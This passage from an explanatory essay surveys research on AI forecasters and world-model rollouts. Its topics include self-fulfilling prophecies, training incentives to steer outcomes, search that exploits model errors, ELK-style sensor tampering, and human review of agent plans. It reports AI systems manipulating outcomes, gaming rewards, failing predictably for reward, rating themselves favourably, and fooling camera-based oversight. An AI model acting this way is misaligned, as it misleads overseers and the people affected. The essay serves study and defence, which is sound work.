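A forecaster that randomises can make well-calibrated forecasts even when reactions to them are abrupt, and Perdomo also proved that developers can find such forecasts efficiently. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within known limits and that forecasts affect only the outcomes, not which cases come up.

One suitable algorithm, K29, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to cases and forecasts like the current one. It then looks for a forecast at which the total is zero. If its forecasts near 30% have been too low and those near 40% too high, it picks a figure in between. After n cases, the developer stops training and answers each new question with a randomly chosen past version of the model. The calibration error shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as in ordinary supervised learning. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo proves that the resulting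 forecaster is also performatively stable.

In the staffing example, such a forecaster could keep its forecasts close to the 15% threshold. If seven forecasts in twelve were at or just below 15% and the rest just above it, outages would occur 15% of the time. Someone who compared all the forecasts of about 15% with the results would find them accurate. But tiny random differences would decide whether the engineers came in, and the manager would never learn how much the engineers reduce the risk.

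Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, allow forecasts to influence both the cases and their outcomes in any way. They study "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model after every case. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per case shrinks to zero.

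They prove that a random mixture of all the models such an algorithm has used is stable to within the average regret. The no-regret guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing the current model, so it also holds if the model's own influence produces the cases. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on those same cases, which is what stability requires once chance variation averages out.

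The mixture is necessary because a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable. In Farina and Perdomo's example, Wisconsin schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, much as the outage risk does at 15%.

Gradient descent, the standard way of training models by small corrections, has no regret if the loss is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards. This result explains why simple models converge, but doesn't guarantee that a language model will, because the loss of a large neural network usually isn't convex in its parameters.

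Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers forecasts with a very strong influence. A video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes the ones with high forecasts. In Hardt's basic model,

average watch time = α × quality + β × forecast,

where β now measures the influence of the forecast. The quality term is the "stable signal", the part of the outcome that the forecasts don't affect. If β is above 1, plain retraining runs out of control, because each forecast produces an even larger one in the next round. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty of strength δ for large forecasts. The next forecast is then

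(α × quality + β × forecast)/(1 + δ).

With positive feedback, this converges whenever β is less than 1 + δ, and the final forecasts are proportional to the videos' quality. The site can therefore rank them correctly even if its own influence is much stronger than the effect of quality.

The figures themselves need not be accurate. With α = 0.1, β = 1.5 and δ = 1, the forecasts settle at 0.2 times quality, while actual watch time is 0.4 times quality. If the site measures both quantities relative to the average video, the only forecast that would come true under the same formula is −0.2 times quality. That forecast ranks the best videos last, so a developer who wants a useful ranking should not insist on accuracy here.

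Hardt also shows how to measure a forecaster's influence from two successive rounds of retraining. In the batch example, the forecast rose by 4 points and then by 0.8. The second change is a fifth of the first, so the influence is 0.2, and the company can calculate the stable forecast of 75% without further rounds. This method could supply the slope of the reaction function, which can't be derived from theory alone. It requires enough data to make chance variation negligible, and it fails if the influence or the underlying repair rate changes between rounds.

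Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models repeatedly trained on a mix of real and model-generated text. That analysis explains when such training remains stable, but not whether a model learns to steer the people who read its forecasts.

### How training could still teach steering

These stability results depend on an update that takes recorded outcomes as given, but reinforcement learning can work differently. Suppose the company's forecaster tries various figures for each kind of batch, waits for the repairs, and is rewarded for accuracy. Forecasts of 83.3% receive a higher reward on average than forecasts of 75%, so training reinforces them. The difference in squared error is only about 0.004 and might be lost in random variation, but it would be easier to detect if forecasts influenced outcomes more strongly. Tan and colleagues' language models, which learned to fail predictably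 when doing so increased their reward, were also trained with reinforcement learning.

In the online exchange *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, one contributor proposes reading a forecast used for training only after its outcome is known, which is the precaution behind counterfactual oracles. Another objects that a superintelligent model could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, even if it never saw one in training.

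Steering could also arise without such rewards, through any of the four routes that Hudson lists. If a model searches internally for the forecast with the best expected score, it gives honest forecasts on historical data because the outcomes are already fixed. Once people act on the forecasts, the same search could favour a forecast that changes the outcome.

Historical data alone can't determine how a model will generalise, because the rules "report the true probability" and "report whatever scores best" fit that data equally well. Rubi and Johannes argue that a forecaster blind to all effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to structure training to make it more likely.

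In *predictors as agents*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant argues that training would favour internal procedures that find high-scoring fixed points. Another responds with an algorithm that simulates about a million worlds in which its current answers are known, then moves those answers 1% of the way towards what would have been correct. Like retraining, this algorithm looks for forecasts that come true and does not favour those that score best. It shows that such a forecaster is possible, but not that training would produce one.

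Developers might also build powerful models without gradient-based updating. An evolutionary method, for example, could score whole models by their results, including any results that a model improved through its influence.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested Hudson's remaining route, selection, in small simulations. In the simplest one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one removes the random variation in the other at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a worse prediction now to make later ones easier.

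Ordinary gradient descent did not learn to make the manipulative guess. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With this added, learners often made the manipulative guess, although the loss formula was the same. Each gradient step still ignored later effects, but learners that had made their future easier had lower losses when the procedure compared them, so it copied them.

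In another test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. Krueger and colleagues wanted it to consider only its immediate reward, which meant defecting every time. But some agents learned to cooperate with their future selves, including some trained with Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. In a simulated news service, recommenders with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and more extensively than recommenders without it. At the same level of performance, they also caused larger changes in who used the service.

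Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed in one long enough to benefit from its own changes. This "context swapping" worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Every environment in the experiments was designed to allow manipulation, and the simple tests used tiny learners. The experiments therefore show that selection can expose an incentive that gradient descent leaves hidden, but not how often this happens in commercial systems. However, a company could easily introduce similar selection by accident, for example by keeping whichever forecaster has the best record in deployment. Consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of selection.

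The argument that training produces stable forecasts is therefore most convincing when developers fit a simple model to recorded outcomes and do not select it for how well it performs in use. The argument is much less convincing for a language model trained by reinforcement learning on the results of its own forecasts.

### How an accurate forecaster can cause harm

Even a forecaster that never learns to steer outcomes can cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing.

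Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the new policy denies them treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital ends up treating the patients who don't benefit and withholding treatment from those who do. With invented figures for 100 patients in each group, the result might look like this:

| | Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | Total alive | AUC |
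|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |
| After the model: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 20 | 90 | 0.75 |

The AUC is a common measure of discrimination, meaning how well a model separates patients who survive from patients who die. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved, even though 20 more patients in every 200 were dying within six months.

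In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some harmful cases, without extreme treatment effects. Their formal results cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

Checking calibration would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. Even when they check, a mismatch doesn't show whether the model has helped or harmed patients. The same paper proves that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes no treatment or changes treatment only where treatment has no effect. A model that improves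 survival will therefore also look miscalibrated.

Retraining would remove even this warning sign, because the next model would learn from the new records to forecast 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The forecast would be correct as long as the hospital left them untreated, and it would give the hospital no reason to change its policy. The model would be stable, calibrated and better at separating the groups than the original, but the patients would be no better off.

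*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a policy can also prevent a hospital from noticing medical progress. Suppose doctors don't offer a form of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. The model puts certain stem-cell transplant recipients in this group. ECMO may later improve enough to save many of them, but since none of them receive it, the hospital's records won't show this.

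Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a more extreme example of a calibrated but unhelpful forecaster. In it, an event's true probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below for higher forecasts. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. If it always forecast 0%, or always 100%, the outcome would match the forecast 99% of the time and the error would be only 0.01.

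Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster must actively steer outcomes, not just match them. But steering for accuracy leaves the same problem as in the bank run. If the event is an outage, forecasts of 0% and 100% score equally well, even though the first nearly prevents the outage and the second nearly guarantees it.

### Relying on a track record

A forecaster can be right for years partly because its manager's reactions help make its forecasts come true. Suppose it predicts that batches with old records have a poor chance of moving smoothly, so the manager assigns her best engineers elsewhere. More of those batches then go wrong. After some retraining, the forecasts match the results. She might reasonably trust the next rollout because of that record, but she has no evidence of how the batches would have gone with better staff.

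*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a philosophical analysis, calls a self-fulfilling prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome to match the prediction, and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. For example, a company might stop maintaining its old payment system after reading a forecast that the system will fail by summer. If the system fails in May, the lack of maintenance caused the failure, but the system might have failed by then anyway. The forecast may have done no harm, but its success isn't good evidence that the forecaster understood the system. The article argues that both kinds of prophecy interfere with learning.

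A poor forecasting record can be equally misleading. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the driver responds and avoids the collision, the prediction turns out wrong. Similarly, a manager who replaces a forecaster because the outages it predicted never happened may lose the more useful system.

She can learn more by comparing results with and without the forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, can use the prediction model. Researchers compare how the two groups' patients fare, not how accurate the forecasts are. A company could likewise give rollouts to some managers and compare outages, lost transactions and costs across the two groups. The trial would measure the combined effect of the forecasts and everyone's reactions to them, including any steering.

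Cases in which someone ignored the forecast are also informative. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model should learn less from outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. It also points to patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. The company could record when a manager approved a plan against the forecaster's advice and give those results more weight in training. These cases may be rare and atypical, though. Managers probably override a forecast when they know something the forecaster doesn't, so the plans they approve may have been better than the average rejected plan.

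Conditional forecasts would also help, since the manager could see what better staffing might achieve. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the medical equivalent, models that predict how a patient would fare under each treatment. Training such models requires either large randomised trials or records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The payment company could collect such evidence for routine batches, but not for a switch it will make only once. For that decision, the manager would have to judge how far a record built on smaller plans applies to a much larger one.

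## How well predicted rollouts match what happens

A rollout can also be wrong because its world model is inaccurate, and how often this happens depends heavily on the setting. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tested how well language models predict the next state of a task when given its true history and the agent's next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real next state exactly. After seeing three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time in ALFWorld, a text game about handling objects in a house, and 57% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A far smaller model, trained for the study on tens of thousands of recorded runs, reached 99.9% in ALFWorld but only 79% in WebShop, where searches return a much wider variety of results.

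These scores are for a single step, and the manager at the payment company has to rely on a whole sequence.

### How errors build up

If a world model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an entire rollout of L steps right with probability p to the power L. At 95% accuracy per step,

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so about four in ten ten-step rollouts contain at least one error. Over fifty steps, only 8% of rollouts would be free of errors. For a 90% chance of getting ten steps right, the model needs about 99% accuracy per step. Most rollouts also have to predict the agent's decisions as well as the world's response to them. If the forecaster gets each of these right 95% of the time, only 36% of ten-step rollouts are entirely correct.

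Real errors cluster in the plans that are harder to predict, so they are not independent. If a model is 99% accurate per step on familiar plans and 91% on unfamiliar ones, and the plans are split evenly between the two, its average is still 95%. But it gets 90% of the familiar ten-step rollouts entirely right and only 39% of the unfamiliar ones. A manager who knew only the average would trust the unfamiliar rollouts too much.

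An early error can also cause later ones, since each prediction builds on the one before it. After one mistake, the model is predicting from a state that never existed and may be unlike anything in its training data. Other mistakes are harmless, as might be the case if customer records finish copying at 9:20 instead of 9:00 and nothing later in the plan depends on the time.

Predictions become less accurate as rollouts get longer, slowly in some measurements and quickly in others. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) checked predicted states in text environments. For ordinary language models, the share that passed fell from 96.1% in the first five steps to 89.4% after step 25. For diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes, it fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. These rates are per step, so most 30-step rollouts would still fail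 at least one check unless the failures were concentrated in a few rollouts.

Predicted images can break down much faster. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares world models on one example from each of six robot tasks. One model's predictions began to differ substantially from reality at step 50, and by step 100 they were badly corrupted in all three examples from a set of long tasks. A different training method reduced the drift.

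For software, *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were better at predicting the next screen than at writing out a whole procedure. Three models, the newest of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the true next state from two options 77% to 86% of the time. When they had to write out a complete procedure for a task, only 50% to 65% of their procedures agreed with the software's documentation. Giving them the relevant tutorial raised this to between 85% and 95%. The scores on the two tests are hard to compare, because guessing alone would score 50% on the first and the second used only 40 tasks. But the improvement with tutorials suggests that many of the errors in the procedures came from missing knowledge about the particular software, which a company can supply.

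A rollout can also start from incorrect information. Song and Cai (2026) observe in *Ask the World Before Acting* that an agent's stored beliefs become outdated as it works. They have the agent look up the real values of selected items and correct its beliefs. In the payment example, a rollout that begins with last month's number of customers will contain errors even if every later step follows correctly, and checking that number is much easier than checking the forecast.

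### Rollouts that are false but consistent

A rollout can still look plausible after an error in the middle. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, had an agent carry out tasks inside each of two world models and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. One world model was a language model with a written description of the environment. The other, Trace2Env, also used rules and examples drawn from records of past runs, and kept an explicit list of what was currently true. The tasks came from ALFWorld and from SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory.

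| Environment | World model | Agent's success when working in the real environment | Success shown in the rollout | Success when the rollout's actions were replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In an example from ALFWorld, the agent tried to set down a box of tissues with a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The prompted model predicted that the box was now in place, and its later predictions were consistent with that. In the real game, the box was still in the agent's hands. Trace2Env predicted that nothing would happen, so the agent asked for help and found the correct command, "move".

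The prompted model's rollouts showed more success than Trace2Env's, so someone comparing them by their predicted outcomes would have preferred the worse forecaster. Reading them for contradictions would not have helped either. If the mistake about "put" was common, it would also explain why almost every replay failed, since the same error would recur each time the command was used.

The small models that Li and colleagues trained on recorded runs did much better in worlds with fixed rules. In ALFWorld, agents that chose their actions inside one of these models succeeded 96% as often as when they worked in the real game. In WebShop, the figure was 67%.

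World models are also getting better at simulating realistic software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including web browsing, phone apps and software engineering, better than general-purpose frontier models do. Long and colleagues tested single-step predictions in seven environments and had another language model score them from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 70 with an ordinary prompt and 76 with Trace2Env. With Trace2Env, it scored 98 on an employee-benefits portal, up from 89, but only 65 on a command-line terminal, up from 56.

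The payment company could probably get good forecasts for routine work that its logs cover thoroughly, but it has hardly any records of events like a switch to a new payment system. Its records may also contain too few failures. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning programs, keeps failed runs in its training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where a forecast is most useful.

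### Searching for the best-looking rollout

If simulating a plan takes little compute, an agent will consider more than two. It can simulate hundreds and present the one whose rollout looks best, which favours overrated plans more strongly than choosing between two does.

Suppose a world model predicts success for 95% of the plans that would work and for 5% of those that would fail. The agent simulates 1,000 candidate plans and proposes one whose rollout shows success.

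| Share of candidates that would really work | Working plans with a successful rollout | Failing plans with a successful rollout | Share of successful rollouts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 1% | About 10 | About 50 | 84% |

The world model is equally accurate in every row. When good plans are rare, most of the plans it predicts will succeed would actually fail. A search is therefore least reliable when good plans are hard to find, which is also when the agent needs it most.

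The more plans the search covers, the more the lowest forecast understates the risk. If every plan has a 20% risk of an outage, and the forecasts scatter around this figure with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the lowest forecast will average about 12% among ten plans, about 7.5% among 100 and about 4% among 1,000. The plan the manager sees would look safer as the search grew, though its real risk would still be 20%.

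*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls it "hallucinating value" when a planner exploits a model's errors and scores plans highly that could never succeed. It reports that several remedies help but none removes the problem. Training an agent on simulated results is also a form of search, as planning is. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes agents that learn from a world model's predicted scores for their experiments because running the experiments costs too much. The paper points out that this training raises the predicted score instead of the real one, which can differ.

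One remedy is to test the highest-rated plans. The system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) carries out a few of the proposals its world model rates highest. It adds the real results to the records the model uses, which improves the model's predictions for similar proposals. The payment company could try the highest-rated plan on a test system before the manager sees it.

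A second forecasting model can also help if it played no part in the search. In the middle row of the table, a second model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would confirm about 90 of the 95 working plans and only about two of the 45 failing ones, reducing the share of false successes from 32% to between 2% and 3%. But two models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

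### Whether accurate rollouts lead to better choices

Better forecasts sometimes lead to better decisions. In *World-In-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used video-generating models to help simulated robots plan. At each decision, the system proposes several plans, the video model predicts what the robot would see under each, and the system picks one. When the task was to identify partly hidden objects, accuracy rose from 50% without a video model to 65% with Runway's Gen4.

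However, the models with the best-looking video didn't always produce the most successful robots. Controllability, or how closely the video follows the specified action, mattered more. For example, a realistic video of a robot turning left doesn't show what will happen if the plan is to turn right. Additional training on recorded actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator. An approver therefore shouldn't treat a realistic-looking rollout as a sign of accuracy.

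Mei and colleagues tested rollouts based on tutorials in agents that operate a computer. They reported that their system completed 6% to 23% more tasks than the next best method, depending on the model and benchmark. Looking further ahead helped up to about three steps. Without tutorials, the benefit levelled off and then declined beyond two steps.

In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the rollouts probably weren't responsible for these gains. Mei and colleagues had not compared their system with one that had no rollouts but still used tutorials and a judge, a model that chooses among proposed actions. Nguyen and colleagues made that comparison on 360 desktop tasks. They also replaced the forecasts with the actual results of each proposed action, which they got by saving the computer's state, carrying out the action,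 taking a screenshot and restoring the saved state. The figures below are from runs of up to 50 steps per task in which Qwen3-VL-32B both proposed and judged the actions.

| Information available | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No tutorial or rollout | 47.4% |
| Real future screens, two steps ahead | 50.6% |
| Tutorial | 57.4% |
| Tutorial and predicted rollouts in words | 51.5% to 54.0% |
| Tutorial and real future screens | 57.5% to 58.0% |

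Perfect foresight added about three points without a tutorial and almost nothing with one, while imperfect forecasts made the results worse. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to sort 2,116 failed runs by cause. The most common cause was that the agent misjudged whether the task was finished. The judge could choose to stop even after seeing a real picture of the future in which the work was incomplete. It also often chose an action that had already failed.

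True future screens did help in some tasks where the tutorial had missed a step and an action had an easily visible effect, such as a new file appearing. All the models came from one family, and none had been trained to read rollouts, so stronger models might benefit more.

Qian and colleagues had reached a similar result with nine vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4. In two puzzle games, a navigation task and a robot task, the agents could simulate actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. With this option, six of the nine models did worse on average, two did slightly better and one was unchanged. The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 5%, but one model's average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5's success rate in one game rose from 77% to 89%. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance on every task.

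On questions about pictures, five of the nine models called the world model in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. The agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. Agents succeeded less often when they ran more simulations, apparently because confused agents kept running them without settling on a plan.

Qian and colleagues noticed that agents often used a simulation to confirm a guess. If the guess was wrong, the simulation could still produce a plausible result that supported it, which made the error harder to correct. They suggest that an agent should simulate several competing guesses and compare the results with what it observes. The manager could similarly ask for a rollout in which the weekend switch fails, alongside the one in which it succeeds.

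In both sets of experiments, models read the rollouts, so the results don't establish how well people would do. They do show that an accurate rollout isn't enough, because a reader who can't tell a finished migration from an unfinished one will make poor decisions even with a perfect forecast.

### Predicting what the agent itself will do

The easiest way to forecast the agent's own choices is to ask the agent. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well this works across nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model configurations from six developers. In one set, a model answers exam questions and then faces a user who disputes its correct answers. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave in on each subject and compared this with how often it had said it would.

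They scored each model's predictions by their correlation with its behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they didn't help identify which situations were riskier.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes what it would do | 0.04 |
| The model first sees its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
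| The model first sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the questions and predicts what capable AI agents in general would do | 0.28 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, with little information specific to the model itself. A different model given the same record predicted better than the model whose record it was (0.28 against 0.19). Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. Asking models about themselves rather than AI agents in general did change the answers in one respect. Where a high rate would be harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower. This favorable self-assessment is consistent with Kaddour and colleagues' finding that agents tend to overestimate their chance of completing a task.

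Other models' behaviour isn't a dependable substitute. Two sets of tests checked whether agents break rules while using tools, which is closer to the payment example than exam questions are. In these tests, the correlations between other models' behaviour and the model's own were −0.09 and 0.38. The models' self-predictions were also poor, at 0.11 and 0.22, though the models made them after seeing only the opening situation, before the long interaction that followed.

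Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that kind of behaviour, but the training also changed it, so a trained model was partly describing how it behaved before training. Learning a self-prediction can change the behaviour it describes, much as publishing a forecast can change the outcome, so a correct self-prediction has to describe the model as it is after learning it.

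A forecaster can look at the agent's internal plan or run the agent in a simulation instead of asking it what it would do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared these methods in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Each prediction covered an agent's next five actions and counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which searches through possible moves before each action, accuracy was 40% when predictions used only the current position and action, and 87% when they also used its internal plan. For agents that don't plan explicitly, running the agent in an accurate world model worked even better.

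Chung and colleagues then made the world models less accurate, for example by making them much smaller. This generally hurt action predictions from simulation more than predictions from internal plans. An agent in a faulty simulation meets situations it never saw in training and may behave differently than it would in the real game, so errors in the world model can also lead to wrong predictions of the agent's actions.

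They also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a particular blue square, which had no effect on its reward. For agents without an explicit plan, access to their internal state didn't improve these predictions, probably because the agents had no use for the information and didn't represent it. A manager may have the same difficulty predicting side effects that never affected the agent's training reward, such as customers receiving duplicate letters.

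These were small game-playing programs. MuZero chooses its moves using the search that Chung and colleagues examined, whereas a language-model agent can write a plan and then not follow it. Running such an agent several times in a copy of its working environment is probably more informative than asking it to describe what it would do, if the copy is good.

### Which errors later results can expose

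Once the manager approves a plan, she can check many parts of its rollout within hours. If the rollout for the weekend switch predicts 300 faulty records and 9,000 turn up, she knows on Sunday morning that the forecast for the rest of the plan is unreliable, and she can stop before the new system opens. Software can also compare the agent's actions with the predicted ones and pause the agent when they differ. These checks limit how far forecast errors compound, because the forecaster can make a new forecast from the real state.

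Probabilities take longer to check. If the forecast risk of an outage is 5% and the true risk is 20%, a single switch will probably go well either way. Over 20 similar switches, the company should expect one outage if the forecasts are right and four if the true risk is 20%. If the true risk were 5%, four or more outages would occur less than 2% of the time, so a record of 20 switches could expose the error. The company could build such a record only for batches of customers.

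The company can use the same kind of record to measure the effect of searching for good-looking rollouts. The plans the search selects will do worse, on average, than their forecasts. The company should measure this shortfall separately for different amounts of search, because the best of 1,000 simulated plans will usually fall further short than the best of ten.

Comparing a rollout's predictions with the results won't reveal consequences that the rollout left out. If it omits duplicate letters, for example, the check will find no mistake, and the company may learn about the letters only from complaints. Someone has to look for omitted consequences separately.

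Errors that made a plan look too bad are the hardest to find, because nobody sees how a rejected plan, or an action that a guardrail blocked, would have turned out. The manager's records will therefore show many more overly optimistic forecasts than overly pessimistic ones, even if the forecaster makes both errors equally often. She might conclude that the forecaster is too optimistic and mark down all its forecasts. She would then reject more good plans, and she couldn't discover this from her records.

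She can recover some of the missing evidence without carrying out rejected plans on real customers. The company can run a rejected plan's technical steps on a test system, as Long and colleagues did when they replayed actions in the real game. It can also ask the forecaster for rollouts of past projects and compare them with what happened, as long as those projects were not in its training data. Neither method shows how people would have reacted to the rejected plan.

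## What reviewers catch and miss

Even if the payment company has dealt with all of this and its manager gets an honest, accurate rollout, she could still approve the wrong plan. The rollout may leave out what matters most to her, or include it where she overlooks it.

### What an accurate forecast can leave out

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls many sensors and machines, and its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the forecast video instead, and the system carries out actions whose video looks good to them.

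The video will show a diamond on its pedestal whether the agent's actions stop a burglar, swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera. A forecast of that video is accurate in all three cases. Better forecasting wouldn't help the people watching, since a perfect predictor would only forecast the misleading picture in finer detail.

To forecast that picture after a theft, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the tampering. That information is part of the system's latent knowledge, and eliciting it means getting the system to report it.

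The payment company could have the same problem without a burglar. Suppose the plan for the weekend switch turns off the monitoring service during the copy and never turns it back on. The rollout correctly predicts a dashboard with no alarms all week, even if customers can't pay. A rollout in words has the same weakness if the company trained its world model on dashboards and logs, because the model learned to predict what those will show.

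Christiano and colleagues agree that more cameras and other independent sensors would help. But a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor, and they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training the predictor to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" rather than relying on people to judge the predicted video. People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, and the predictor could learn to match those answers in two ways. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, so correctly labelled training data can't separate them. If people mislabel a few cases, training favours the simulator,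 because it copies their mistakes. After a theft that people couldn't detect, the simulator would say that the diamond is safe.

A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks at why the predictor expects to see a diamond. If the reason differs from the usual one, the system raises an alarm, without anyone having to rely on its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt, then used a simple classifier to look for the right answer in the models' internal activity. The classifier recovered most of what the wrong answers hid, though less on questions harder than those it was trained on. The researchers had planted the fault and knew the right answers, which the manager wouldn't know.

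### Judging a plan by reading it

Reviewers also miss flaws that are visible in a plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an assistant based on the now-old GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out. Three plans were sound and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct the agent's actions as it worked, do both or do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. The table covers the 63 people who could do neither.

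| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set weekday alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one. Across all four groups, the correlation between trust and plan quality was only 0.06.

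The credit card payment usually went through despite the flawed plan, so trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. But the currency plan put two transactions into one step, and because the agent could take only one action per step, it always missed one. In the Japan task the plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that broke the instructions. Nobody could have learned this from reading the plan. A rollout that predicted the agent's choice might have revealed the problem. He and colleagues suggest something similar, in which the agent simulates the whole task and people check the outcome before deciding whether to step in.

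Editing the plans did little good. Average plan quality fell slightly, mainly because people damaged sound plans. When people could edit plans but not correct actions, the alarm task succeeded 75% of the time instead of 95%. Only 10% to 13% of editors ended up with both currency transactions. Correcting the agent as it worked helped more with the trip, raising success from 6% to 23%, but most people still got the wrong itinerary. The money in these tasks was imaginary, and participants earned five pence for a good plan or correct result, so people with more to lose might read more carefully.

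Professionals also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put real effort into drafting plans with their agents, and several later treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, with one explaining, "I just look at the plan."

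Interviewees also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries, and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, which is weak reassurance if both models learned from similar data. Few watched an agent while it worked. Some did read every line of code, and most gave their agents small tasks, which limits the harm from skimming. Interviews can't show how often these shortcuts fail, but a manager who reads a predicted rollout instead of checking the work would be relying on the same assumption, that the agent will do what the rollout describes.

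### How often people approve

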